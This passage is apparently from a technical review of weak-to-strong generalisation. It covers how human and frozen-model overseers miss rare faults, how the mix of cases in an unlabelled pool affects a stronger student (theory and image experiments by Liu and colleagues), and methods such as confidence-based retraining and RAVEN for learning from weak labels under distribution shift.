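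Expertise offers little protection, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. Wolfe and colleagues also tested newly trained airport screeners on five sets of bags, of which only the fourth contained many banned objects. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners detected more in that set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth.

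People's chance of spotting a target depends on how rare that kind of target is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer who sees many faults may therefore still miss an unusual one.

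### Reviewing the output of AI

People who check AI output also miss many faults, though it is less clear how much of this is due to the rarity of faults. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that in work by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers planted.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, comes closer to a change of mix. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions, on which the radiologists formed their trust, were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures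 were 82% and 46%. Because the comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, it doesn't isolate the effect of the flawless start.

People adjust when they see an AI tool's faults. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues gave 577 people an AI diagram tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less. Faults that give no visible sign are harder to learn from. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), based on interviews with 12 everyday users of AI, found that they could describe lapses in their own checking but often had not noticed them at the time.

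### What reduces the misses

In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection of rare targets was placing short bursts of high-prevalence trials with feedback among low-prevalence blocks without feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they lowered the criterion without changing discrimination.

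A related method inserts known targets into the work and tells people afterwards whether they found them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports fewer misses with this method, but the benefit for a given target depended on how often that target was among those inserted. Inserting known encryption flaws might therefore do little to help a reviewer find login flaws. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

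Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant test for AI training in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. They first reanalysed an experiment in which students classified blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew this, individual students missed 51% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote of seven students missed even more. Voting amplifies an error that most voters share. For example, if each of three independent raters misses a case 60% of the time, their majority misses it 65% of the time.

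Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. In the pool of unlabelled images, 20% always showed cancerous cells. Another set, a third of all the images people saw, had known answers and came with feedback, and the researchers made either 20% or 50% of these cancerous. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms, although the mix of those images had not changed.

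With feedback at 20%, yes-or-no answers pooled from nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The researchers also asked other participants for probabilities, which they corrected using the images with known answers. The correction turns a stated probability p into f(p) by

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

where β shifts all the answers up or down and α stretches or compresses them. Applied first to individuals and then to the pooled answers, it cut misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Applying it only to individuals made their misses more common, because it left the pooled probabilities too low.

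Image classifiers trained on the yes-or-no labels also picked up most of the bias. Those labels missed 28% of cancerous cells, and the classifiers missed 24%.

### How far the analogy with weak models holds

Both a weak model and a person can keep using a threshold learned on one mix of cases when they label another, as the earlier overseer did after learning to ignore a warning light. The errors fall mostly on one kind of case, so more labels from similar overseers do little to cancel them.

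Unlike a human reviewer, a frozen model, whose weights no longer change, gives a case the same score whatever other cases surround it. The company's grader therefore stays at 60% on the same kind of security change, however many the backlog contains. A human reviewer's 60% could rise or fall with the mix of cases in the backlog, just as the radiologists' miss rate on the same cancers depended on where they saw them. So a balanced test of human raters can badly understate how much they will miss in a pool where faults are rare.

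People also don't always adapt in the same direction. When faults are rare, people who know this tend to miss more of them, while people who don't may start to see faults that aren't there. An experiment with a frozen classifier as the overseer can't reproduce either change, or the lapses of attention that come with long, uneventful work. Feedback during the work can shift people's labels, as it did in the field experiment by Epping and colleagues, whereas a frozen classifier needs retraining or a new threshold to change its labels.

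This contrast is weaker for language models, because they can respond to a stated error rate without any change to their weights. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check drafts containing nine figures each against company filings. When the prompt gave the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When the prompt gave a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts.

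## What does a student lose when rare cases are more or less common in the pool?

Even when the overseer is frozen, the mix of cases in the pool affects the student, because it determines which of the overseer's labels the student learns from. Developers can often choose this mix. The company, for example, could have its grader label the whole backlog, half of which is security changes, or a selection with far fewer of them. Liu and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments on images, that a pool rich in rare cases often makes the student worse if the overseer learned from few of them, even though the student needs practice on such cases.

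### A model with core and group features

Liu and colleagues study a regression task, in which the answer is a number. Every case x has two kinds of features. Its core features z(x) determine the right answer, and its group features ξ(x) indicate whether it belongs to the majority or the minority. For the cows and camels, the core features describe the animal and the group features describe how typical the background is. The right answer is

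y = z(x)ᵀβ* + ε

where β* holds the true coefficients, one for each of the d_z core features, and ε is random noise with variance σ_y². The core features follow the same normal distribution in both groups. The group features follow a normal distribution centred on 0 in the majority and on μ_ξ in the minority, with variance σ_ξ² in every direction. They don't appear in the equation, so a perfect model would ignore them.

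The overseer's representation mixes core and group features. It contains each core feature alone and multiplied by each of p_T − 1 group features, so the overseer has to learn p_T coefficients per core feature. The coefficients on the products should all be zero. The student's representation has the same form but only p_S coefficients per core feature, where p_S is no larger than p_T. With 100 core features, p_T = 5 and p_S = 2, the overseer has to estimate 500 coefficients and the student 200. The rationale for the smaller p_S is that a strong model may have learned in pretraining where cows and camels live, which lets it represent a typical background compactly, while a weaker model needs a longer description.

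As usual, the overseer fits n true labels by least squares, and the student then fits the overseer's labels for N pool cases the same way. The minority's share is again η_ℓ in the training mix, η_u in the pool and η_t in the target. Setting η_t = 0 tests performance on the majority alone, η_t = 1 on the minority alone, and η_t = ½ on a balanced mix.

Both representations include the core features on their own, so both models can express the right rule exactly. The overseer errs only because its training labels are noisy and few, which is the problem of thin coverage. The student can do better because it has fewer unnecessary coefficients that can fit that noise.

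### The two risk formulas

The theorems give each model's excess risk, which is its expected squared error beyond the noise in the answers. They apply in a limit where the number of core features and the two sample sizes grow in proportion. For the overseer, the excess risk is

σ_y² γ_z × [ p_T + (η_t − η_ℓ)² ‖μ_T‖² / σ_ξ² ]

- **γ_z** is d_z / n, the number of core features per training label.
- **p_T** is the cost of estimating so many coefficients from noisy labels. The overseer pays it even if nothing shifts.
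- **μ_T** is the difference between the average minority case and the average majority case, measured in the overseer's group features. The ratio ‖μ_T‖² / σ_ξ² says how well separated the groups are.
- **(η_t − η_ℓ)²** makes the cost of that separation grow with the difference between the training mix and the target.

For the student, the excess risk is

σ_y² γ_z × [ 1 + ‖Ξ‖² + ‖(η_u − η_ℓ)μ_T + (η_t − η_u)Ξμ_S‖² / σ_ξ² + E ]

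- **Ξ** is a matrix that measures the overlap between the two models' group features. It is zero if they have nothing in common, and ‖Ξ‖², the sum of its squared entries, is at most p_S − 1.
- **μ_S** is the student's counterpart of μ_T.
- **E** is proportional to d_z / N, so it becomes negligible when the pool is large.

The student never sees the overseer's training data, yet its risk contains (η_u − η_ℓ)μ_T. A one-dimensional case shows why. Imagine one core feature z, one group feature t and a right answer of y = z. The overseer fits y = z(a + bt). The correct values are a = 1 and b = 0, but noise in the labels leaves b slightly wrong. A fitted line is most reliable at the average of its training data, which here is t = η_ℓμ. At any other t, the overseer's multiplier for z is off by

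e + b(t − η_ℓμ)

where e is its error at the average. Now suppose the student has no access to t. It has to use a single multiplier for z, and least squares gives it the average of the overseer's multipliers over the pool. The average t in the pool is η_uμ, so the student's multiplier is off by e + b(η_u − η_ℓ)μ.

Errors that vary from case to case within the pool average out, so the overseer's p_T shrinks to 1 for this student. The error at the pool's average remains however large the pool is, because every label comes from the same overseer with the same wrong b.

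A student with partial access to t also copies part of the wrong slope. This adds ‖Ξ‖² to its risk. It also adds the vector (η_t − η_u)Ξμ_S, because the copied slope causes further error wherever the target differs from the pool.

If the pool has the same mix as the overseer's training data and is large, the gain is

σ_y² γ_z × [ (p_T − 1 − ‖Ξ‖²) + (η_t − η_ℓ)² (‖μ_T‖² − ‖Ξμ_S‖²) / σ_ξ² ]

The first bracketed term can't be negative. The rest is positive as long as ‖Ξμ_S‖ is smaller than ‖μ_T‖, in which case the difference between the training mix and the target also harms the student less than it harms the overseer. The gain is larger when the two models' group features have less in common, because a student with similar features can copy more of the overseer's errors.

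### The best mix for the pool

With a large pool, η_u affects the student's risk only through the squared length of one vector. Writing v for Ξμ_S, we can rearrange that vector as

η_u(μ_T − v) − (η_ℓμ_T − η_t v)

Its squared length is a quadratic in η_u. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best minority fraction for the pool:

η_u* = [ η_ℓ‖μ_T‖² − (η_ℓ + η_t) μ_Tᵀv + η_t‖v‖² ] / ‖μ_T − v‖²

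This is easier to read as a departure from the overseer's own mix:

η_u* = η_ℓ + (η_t − η_ℓ) × (‖v‖² − μ_Tᵀv) / ‖μ_T − v‖²

If the two models' group features have nothing in common, v is zero and the best pool has exactly the overseer's training mix, whatever the target looks like. In the company's case, that means a pool with 5% security changes even though the student will face 20%. From 10,000 backlog changes, half of each kind, the company would keep all 5,000 routine ones and only 263 of the security ones. (It would pay something for the smaller pool through the term E.)

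When the features overlap, the best minority fraction can rise or fall. With η_ℓ = 0.1, η_t = 0.5 and v half as long as μ_T, it rises to 18% if v is perpendicular to μ_T. If v instead points in the same direction as μ_T, the formula gives −30%, so the best feasible pool has no minority cases. In simulations with 2,048 core features and largely unrelated group features, Liu and colleagues found that the gain peaked very close to η_u = η_ℓ, both for an overseer trained on 10% minority cases and for one trained on 50%.

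### Can the student end up worse than its overseer?

Liu and colleagues illustrate failure with an overseer trained on 40% minority cases, a pool with 10% and a balanced test, so η_ℓ = 0.4, η_u = 0.1 and η_t = 0.5. The group features have nothing in common and the pool is large. Writing s for the separation ‖μ_T‖² / σ_ξ², and leaving out the common factor σ_y²γ_z, the overseer's risk is p_T + 0.01s and the student's is 1 + 0.09s. The gain is therefore

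(p_T − 1) − 0.08s

which turns negative once s exceeds 12.5(p_T − 1). The table evaluates it for p_T = 2 and two separations, which put the groups' averages about 3.2 and exactly 5 standard deviations apart.

| | s = 10 | s = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's risk | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| Student's risk, 10% minority in the pool | 1.90 | 3.25 |
| Gain | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Student's risk, 40% minority in the pool | 1.00 | 1.00 |
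| Gain | 1.10 | 1.25 |

At the larger separation, the mismatched pool turns a gain of 1.25 into a loss of 1.

This threshold can't hold for a test set made up of two distinct groups, even though it follows from the formulas. The risk on such a set is the weighted average of the risks on the two groups, so it must be linear in η_t, but the formulas are quadratic. Under the same formulas, the overseer's risk is p_T + 0.16s on the majority alone (η_t = 0) and p_T + 0.36s on the minority alone (η_t = 1), while the student's risk is 1 + 0.09s on both. If the student beats its overseer on each group, it must also beat it on any mix of the two.

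The discrepancy comes from a step in the derivation that gives the group features a second moment of σ_ξ²I + η²μμᵀ. A mixture of two groups has η in place of η². The formulas are correct for a single blended population whose average moves from 0 to μ as η rises from 0 to 1, but not for two groups that change in frequency.

Much of the theory doesn't depend on this step. In a true mixture, a student whose features carry no information about the group still has an error proportional to (η_u − η_ℓ)², though with a smaller constant, so its best pool still has the same mix as the overseer's training data.

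The student can still do worse than the overseer, but on different targets. Suppose p_T = 2 and the company's student is tested on routine changes alone, with η_ℓ = 0.05 and η_u = 0.5. The overseer's risk is 2 + 0.0025s and the student's is 1 + 0.2025s, so the student is worse once s exceeds 5. A true mixture gives the same threshold. The grader was good at routine changes because it had seen so many of them, and a student that learned from a backlog full of security changes would lose some of that skill.

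### Why balancing the pool can backfire

An overseer trained on few minority cases makes its worst errors on them. In the theory, a balanced pool contains more of these errors, and the student learns their average. With η_ℓ = 0.05, s = 10 and unrelated group features, the student's risk rises from 1.0 when the pool also has 5% minority cases to 3.0 when it has 50%. Because this student can't tell the groups apart, its risk rises equally on both, even though it trains on ten times as many minority cases.

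If the weak-to-strong gain falls as the pool becomes more balanced, the student has become less accurate. The fall can't come from a better overseer, because the overseer is fixed before anyone assembles the pool, so its accuracy on the target doesn't depend on η_u.

In Liu and colleagues' model, balancing the pool makes the student noticeably fairer only when the pool is small. They define group disparity as the difference between a model's risks on the majority and the minority. For unrelated group features, the student's disparity is proportional to 1 − 2η_u and doesn't depend on the overseer's mix, so a balanced pool brings it to zero. But the disparity also shrinks to zero as the pool grows, whatever the pool's mix. With plenty of unlabelled cases, balancing therefore leaves the student worse on both groups without making it fairer. With a small pool, developers would have to choose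 between equal accuracy and higher accuracy.

### Tests on four image datasets

Liu and colleagues then tested the idea on image classification, using four datasets in which a misleading cue usually goes with the right answer. They paired five pretrained vision models in all ten possible ways, with the less accurate model of each pair as the overseer. They froze the pretrained parts and trained only a classification head. The test sets were balanced.

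In one set of runs, the overseer learned from a balanced mix and the researchers raised the minority's share of the pool from zero. In the other, the overseer learned from the dataset's natural mix, with few or no minority cases, and the researchers raised the minority's share of the pool from its natural level to 50%. The pool's total size stayed the same. The table counts the pairs in which the gain in average accuracy moved as the theory predicts.

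| Dataset | What the model classifies, and the cue | Natural minority share | Balanced overseer: gain rose | Biased overseer: gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water and land birds, by background | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | Young and old faces, by gender | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | Cats and dogs, by indoor or outdoor scene | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object, by background | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

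The results for balanced overseers are weak evidence for the theory, because on almost any account of learning, a more balanced pool would probably help a student facing a balanced test. The results for biased overseers are stronger evidence, because the usual advice to balance the data predicts the opposite. With a more balanced pool, the gain fell in 32 of 40 comparisons, and the student's accuracy fell with it, since the overseer was the same throughout.

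The effect also appeared in the group on which each model did worst, which extra minority images might have been expected to help. In the three datasets with clearly defined groups, adding these images to the pool reduced the gain in worst-group accuracy in 22 of 30 comparisons.

The 40 comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse five models and four datasets, and a count doesn't show the size of each change. Weak supervision could still help when the overseer was biased. When the pool had the same natural mix as the overseer's training data, the gain averaged over the ten pairs was positive on all four datasets.

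### Retraining on the confident cases

To repair the damage, Liu and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require anyone to know which group a case belongs to:

1. Train the student on all of the overseer's labels, as usual.
2. Rank the pool by how confident the student is in its predictions and keep the most confident fraction, for example 40%.
3. Train the student again on the overseer's labels for those cases, using a loss function that is more tolerant of wrong labels.

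That loss is called generalised cross-entropy. If the student gives the overseer's label a probability P, the loss is

(1 − P^q) / q

where q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −ln P. For larger q, the influence of each case on the student's weights is its influence under ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by P^q. With q = 0.7, a label to which the student gives 90% keeps 93% of its usual influence, but one to which the student gives 1% keeps only 4%. A confident student can therefore disagree with its overseer at little cost.

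The researchers tried this with biased overseers and balanced pools, and the reverse. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean improvement was 7.0% on Waterbirds, 4.3% on BFFHQ, 7.5% on BG-COCO and 11.7% on ImageNet-9. These percentages are relative to accuracy under ordinary weak-to-strong training, so a rise from 80% to 85.6% is a 7% improvement. All three failures involved a biased overseer, a balanced pool and the vision model MAE.

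On Waterbirds, the method also did better than a confidence loss that Burns and colleagues proposed, which reinforces the student's own confident predictions. The method's mean relative improvement was more than 5 percentage points higher in both settings.

Liu and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time to find out which mattered. The table shows the resulting loss of average accuracy in percentage points, as a range over the four datasets.

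| Change to the method | Biased overseer, balanced pool | Balanced overseer, biased pool |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the whole pool | 2.7 to 5.1 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
| Use ordinary cross-entropy | 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.5 |

When the overseer was biased, most of the improvement came from selecting the cases the student was most confident about. This helped because, on the three datasets with defined groups, those cases came almost exclusively from the majority, and both the overseer and the student nearly always labelled them correctly. Selecting them lowers the minority's share of the pool and brings it closer to the overseer's training mix, as the theory recommends.

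The company's grader labels 77.5% of the backlog correctly. If 95% of the cases the student is confident about were routine, and the grader were as accurate on them as on other cases of the same kind, 93.25% of its labels for them would be correct.

So the method helps partly by discarding minority cases, but in these experiments the minority usually still benefited. With a biased overseer and a balanced pool, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by a relative 32% on average, more than four times the gain in average accuracy. That makes sense if the right rule is the same for both groups. A gull is recognisable by its shape on land or on water, so a student can learn the shape from correctly labelled gulls on water and use it to recognise gulls on land. Wrong labels for gulls on land would only make the shape harder to learn.

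Filtering out low-confidence cases would be riskier for security changes. An encryption flaw may look unlike anything in a routine change, and a student that never sees one during retraining has no chance to learn to recognize it. Confidence can't distinguish a minority case with a bad label from one that is difficult but informative. A developer who uses this method should therefore check accuracy on the minority separately, which requires true labels for some minority cases.

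The method also depends on some outside knowledge. When the overseer was biased and the pool was balanced, Liu and colleagues considered only fractions up to 60%, to filter for the majority. This choice relied on knowing which of the two was biased. They chose the fraction and q by grid search, and when they needed a validation set, they used a fifth of the balanced test data, which has true labels. A company without such data would have to guess these settings.

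Other remedies improve the labels without changing the pool, either by reweighting groups in the overseer's training data or by combining several weak models, as Jeon and colleagues do.

### When the student can copy every error

*High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same two stages under different assumptions. Both models learn linear rules and, in this part of the analysis, use the same features. The inputs have covariance matrix Σ_s in the overseer's training mix and Σ_t in the pool, so any feature can vary more or less in the pool than in the training mix. The target has the same distribution as the pool.

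If the pool is unlimited, the student's coefficients become identical to the overseer's, so the student gains nothing and inherits all the damage that the change of mix did to the labels. In Liu and colleagues' theory, however, an unlimited pool is best for the student. The two theories disagree because a student with the overseer's features can reproduce each of the overseer's errors exactly, while a student with different features can only fit their average. Whether a large pool helps therefore depends heavily on how similar the two models are.

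Ildiz and colleagues also treat the case in which both models have fewer training cases than features. Many sets of coefficients then fit the labels perfectly, and both models use the one with the smallest total size, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero. If the features are uncorrelated, the overseer keeps on average this fraction of a true coefficient:

λ_s / (λ_s + τ_s)

Here λ_s is the variance of the feature in the overseer's training mix, and τ_s is a constant that is larger when training cases are scarcer. The student keeps a fraction λ_t / (λ_t + τ_t) of what the overseer's labels convey, where λ_t and τ_t are defined the same way for the pool. The student therefore ends up with the product of the two fractions.

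Suppose τ_s and τ_t are both 0.25. For a feature with a variance of 1 in both distributions, each model keeps 80% of the coefficient in its training labels, so the student ends up with 64% of the true coefficient. If the feature varied little in the overseer's training mix (λ_s = 0.05) but has a variance of 1 in the pool, the overseer keeps 17% and the student ends up with 13%. With true labels, the student would have kept 80%. The student has plenty of cases in which the feature matters, but the overseer's labels hardly reflect it. Random error from noise adds to this loss.

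The reverse change does less harm. A feature that varied widely in the overseer's training but hardly varies in the pool also ends up at 13%. But the feature hardly affects the answers in the target either, because the target resembles the pool.

In this theory, a student with fewer cases than features can learn better from weak labels than from true ones, giving a PGR above 1. This happens when the overseer's coefficients are distorted in a way that offsets the student's own shrinkage. With more cases than features, no overseer's labels can beat true ones. Even an ideal overseer doesn't change how fast the student's error falls as the pool grows, at least when the sizes of the features and of their effects follow power laws.

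Ildiz and colleagues ran an image experiment in which small convolutional networks labeled images for a pretrained ResNet-50. They did not deliberately change the mix of cases. The ResNet-50 students beat their overseers but did not beat a ResNet-50 trained on true labels. The researchers attribute the second result to the overseers' failure to select the right features, so the ideal overseer may be hard to obtain in practice.

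A third theory also suggests that a larger pool has limited value. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, treat a language model's output as a mixture of hidden concepts, such as different tasks. The strong model before alignment and the aligned model that developers want differ only in the proportions of these concepts. The weak labels are also biased. In the regression version, a student trained on weak labels doesn't converge to the desired model however much data it gets, even if it also trains on data from the original strong model. Having the strong model revise the labels first also leaves an irreducible error. The mismatch is between two versions of the strong model, so these results bear only indirectly on a mismatch between the cases an overseer was trained on and the pool it labels.

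### What frozen image models leave untested

Training only a linear head on frozen features keeps the overlap Ξ between the two models fixed, which suits the theory. Developers who fine-tune a whole language model also change its features. The student might then learn to represent the cues its overseer relied on, which would move it towards the case that Ildiz and colleagues analyse, where a larger pool makes the student a more faithful copy. It might also learn better features of its own. *From Linear to Nonlinear* begins to address this with a proof for a two-layer network that learns its features from a linear model's labels, but the data in that proof contain signals of varying difficulty rather than groups whose proportions change.

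The images are a favourable case for learning from the majority because the cue is separate from the object, and the object decides the label in the same way in both groups. In text, the cue is often harder to separate from what decides the label. If a code change concerns encryption, for example, that is both a sign of its group and part of what makes an error dangerous. Liu and colleagues didn't test language tasks or preference comparisons, so it's unclear whether a balanced pool would also backfire when a biased reward model scores a policy's responses.

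The theory also assumes a frozen overseer, but a human reviewer's threshold for calling a change unsafe can shift with the mix of cases. A pool that matched the reviewer's past experience could keep that threshold where it was. This would be an additional advantage if the threshold was good, and an additional disadvantage if it was already too high because unsafe changes had always been rare.

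## What happens when weak models label unfamiliar data?

The pools in Liu and colleagues' experiments mostly contained familiar groups of cases in new proportions. Jeon and colleagues studied a larger change, in which the overseer labels kinds of data missing from its training, such as tissue samples from a new hospital. They trained the student on the pool and tested it on further cases from the same distribution, so the mismatch could harm the student only through the overseer's labels.

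### Nineteen kinds of corrupted image

The first test used ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 categories, and ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as noise, blur or fog. AlexNet learned from clean images and labelled corrupted ones. A stronger student network, a pretrained ResNet-50, then learned from those labels. The student recovered 74% of the gap on clean images, but it was less accurate than AlexNet on 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption.

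That count averages the PGR from two versions of the experiment. The student did worse than its overseer on 6 corruptions with the original AlexNet, and on 14 with copies of AlexNet whose final layer the researchers had retrained from scratch. Fog seems to be included by mistake. The paper gives it a PGR of −2.75% in the second version, but the accuracies beside that figure, 13.92% for the overseer and 14.04% for the student, imply a slightly positive PGR. Correcting this would lower the count to 10 of the 19 corruptions.

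Some accuracies from the second version show the range of outcomes:

| Corruption | Overseer | Student | Student with true labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 44.3% | 47.7% | 60.1% | 20.9% |
| JPEG compression | 35.7% | 35.0% | 53.2% | −4.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 4.7% | 3.9% | 40.1% | −2.2% |
| Glass blur | 9.6% | 7.8% | 31.8% | −7.8% |

When the student did worse than its overseer, the gap was less than two points. It fell further short of the accuracy it could have reached with true labels. On noisy images, that was 40%, but more than 95% of AlexNet's labels were wrong, and the student stayed at 4%.

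The performance gap recovered (PGR) depended strongly on how accurate the overseer was on the corrupted data. In the first version, AlexNet was at least 37% accurate on four corruptions, and the student recovered between 10% and 44% of the gap on those four. On the other 15, the student never recovered more than 6%.

### New cameras, hospitals and exams

Jeon and colleagues then studied naturally occurring shifts. Three involve images: animals photographed by camera traps in new locations (iWildCam), tumour detection in tissue from new hospitals (Camelyon17) and satellite images from a different period (FMoW). Two involve text: Amazon reviews by new reviewers, and a change from Indian medical exam questions (MedMCQA) to American ones (MedQA).

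The last two involve preferences. A small reward model learns from one set of comparisons, then picks the better response in pairs of another kind. The student learns from these choices through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The score is a win rate, or how often GPT-4o prefers the student's responses after this training to its responses before.

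Each student in the table learned from a single overseer without any special method. The PGRs for images are averages over ten runs, so they don't exactly match the PGRs calculated from the average accuracies.

| Shift | Overseer and student | Overseer | Student | Student with true labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | AlexNet, DINO ViT-B/8 | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% | 4.2% |
| Camelyon17 | AlexNet, DINO ViT-B/8 | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 2.5% |
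| FMoW | AlexNet, DINO ViT-B/8 | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% | −1.3% |
| Amazon reviews | Llama 1B, Llama 8B | 68.2% | 68.6% | 72.2% | 10.9% |
| Amazon reviews | Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 7B | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 30.4% |
| Amazon reviews | Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 14B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 75.7% | 49.7% |
| MedMCQA to MedQA | Qwen 0.5B, Meditron 7B | 25.7% | 26.0% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| MedMCQA to MedQA | Qwen 0.5B, Meditron 70B | 25.7% | 27.6% | 36.4% | 17.5% |
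| Helpfulness to harmlessness | Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 7B | 59.8% | 61.4% | 67.0% | 21.8% |
| Summaries to human-like chat | Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 7B | 57.5% | 67.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |

### How much of this is due to the shift?

The image results look the worst. The students recovered almost none of the more than 30 points of accuracy that true labels would have added, whereas the same pair of models had a PGR of 61% on ordinary ImageNet. But Jeon and colleagues did not run iWildCam, Camelyon17 or FMoW with an overseer trained on the new locations, hospitals or period. ImageNet is a different task, so some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves. The ImageNet-C test is better evidence on this point because it changes only the images.

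The Amazon review experiments were also run without a shift, with the overseer labelling reviews like those it had learned from. PGR was 31.0% for the Llama pair and 52.6% for the smaller Qwen pair without the shift, compared with 10.9% and 30.4% with new reviewers. The Llama student's accuracy gain over its overseer fell only slightly, from 0.49 points without the shift to 0.43 with it, and the Qwen student's rose from 0.90 to 1.35. PGR fell mostly because the gap between overseer and ceiling more than doubled, as the overseers got about 1.5 points worse on the new reviewers and the ceilings rose. The shifted runs also had more fine-tuning data, so the two versions differ in more than the overseer's familiarity with the reviews.

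The harmlessness test shows almost no effect from the shift. Students reached a win rate of 61.4% when their overseers had learned from comparisons about helpfulness and 61.5% when they had learned from comparisons about harmlessness, which gives PGRs of 21.8% and 23.3%. The shifted version again had more data, three times as much, which could have masked some harm. The paper also lists the same overseer win rate, 59.82%, for both versions even though the overseers learned from different data, so it's unclear whether the overseer trained on helpfulness was any worse at this task.

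In the smaller medical test, the PGR of 17.9% comes from a gain of 0.3 points out of a possible 1.9. The overseer's accuracy of 25.7% is also about what guessing would give on questions with four options, so a stronger model could learn little from its labels, with or without a shift.

Small denominators can distort PGR much more than this. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on a dataset where the overseer scored 87.97%, the student 88.79% and a student trained on true labels 88.05%. The student's PGR was about 1,000%, although it beat the overseer by less than one point.

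### Letting the student choose among overseers

Models that differ only in their random training seed can perform very differently on unfamiliar data. Jeon and colleagues' image overseers scored within about two points of one another on data like their training data. On the new data, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 6.6 points for iWildCam and 5.2 for Camelyon17. A developer would want to use whichever overseer is most accurate on the new data, but has no true labels to identify it.

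Their method, RAVEN (short for robust adaptive weighting), tries to learn this during the student's training:

1. Train several weak models, usually three, on the same data with different random seeds. Their parameters stay fixed from then on.
2. Find the cases in the pool on which all of them give the same answer. Train the student on these for the first 10%, 20% or 50% of training, using the plain average of the overseers' predictions as the label.
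3. Switch to the whole pool. The label for a case x is now Σ θᵢfᵢ(x), where fᵢ(x) is the prediction of overseer i and θᵢ is its weight. The weights start equal and always add up to 1.
4. At each step, adjust both the student and the weights so that the student's predictions match the combined labels more closely.

The loss in step 4 is cross-entropy, which is linear in the labels, so one can write it as

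Σ θᵢCᵢ

where Cᵢ is the student's average loss on the labels of overseer i alone. Suppose the student typically gives a probability of 60% to the labels of the first overseer, 50% to those of the second and 40% to those of the third. The three losses are then 0.51, 0.69 and 0.92. Equal weights give a total of 0.71, and moving weight to the first overseer brings it down towards 0.51.

So the weights measure how well each overseer agrees with the student, and the loss doesn't use the true labels. The method therefore needs its warm-up, because an untrained student agrees with one overseer more than another largely by chance, and the weights could make that difference permanent.

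In practice, the overseer that the student agrees with most tends to be the most accurate one. Jeon and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation, but it assumes that the overseers' average predictions already roughly match those of the best overseer. In their account, the student learns this average first, so it agrees most with the best overseer. If most of the overseers shared a mistake that the best one avoided, then by the same argument the student would agree most with the overseers that were wrong.

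For preferences, the researchers had to change the DPO loss. The standard loss uses only the overseers' choice between the two responses, so the weights would have no effect. Their version weights each response by the combined reward models' probability that it is the better one.

### What RAVEN recovers

The table gives PGR under distribution shift for a student with one overseer, with the plain average of three, and with RAVEN using three.

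| Shift | One overseer | Average of three | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (mean of three datasets) | 1.8% | 10.4% | 16.1% |
| Amazon reviews, Llama 8B student | 10.9% | 7.0% | 74.6% |
| Amazon reviews, Qwen 7B student | 30.4% | 29.2% | 85.9% |
| Amazon reviews, Qwen 14B student | 49.7% | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| MedMCQA to MedQA, 7B student | 17.9% | −2.6% | 42.6% |
| MedMCQA to MedQA, 70B student | 17.5% | 3.6% | 19.0% |
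| Helpfulness to harmlessness | 21.8% | 40.6% | 58.9% |
| Summaries to human-like chat | 40.6% | 41.5% | 50.5% |

Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN improves performance gap recovered (PGR) on images by 55%, a relative figure that reflects a rise from 10.4% to 16.1%, or 5.7 percentage points. Average accuracy rose from 49.7% to 52.0%, while training on true labels would have given about 84%. RAVEN does better than the alternatives on these datasets, but most of the accuracy gap remains.

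The gains on text were sometimes much larger, but not for the largest students. RAVEN improved PGR over a single overseer by only 3.9 points with the Qwen 14B student and 1.5 points with Meditron 70B. On ImageNet-C, it turned most of the negative PGRs positive, and only frost and glass blur stayed below zero. But it recovered more than about 5% of the gap only for changes in saturation and brightness.

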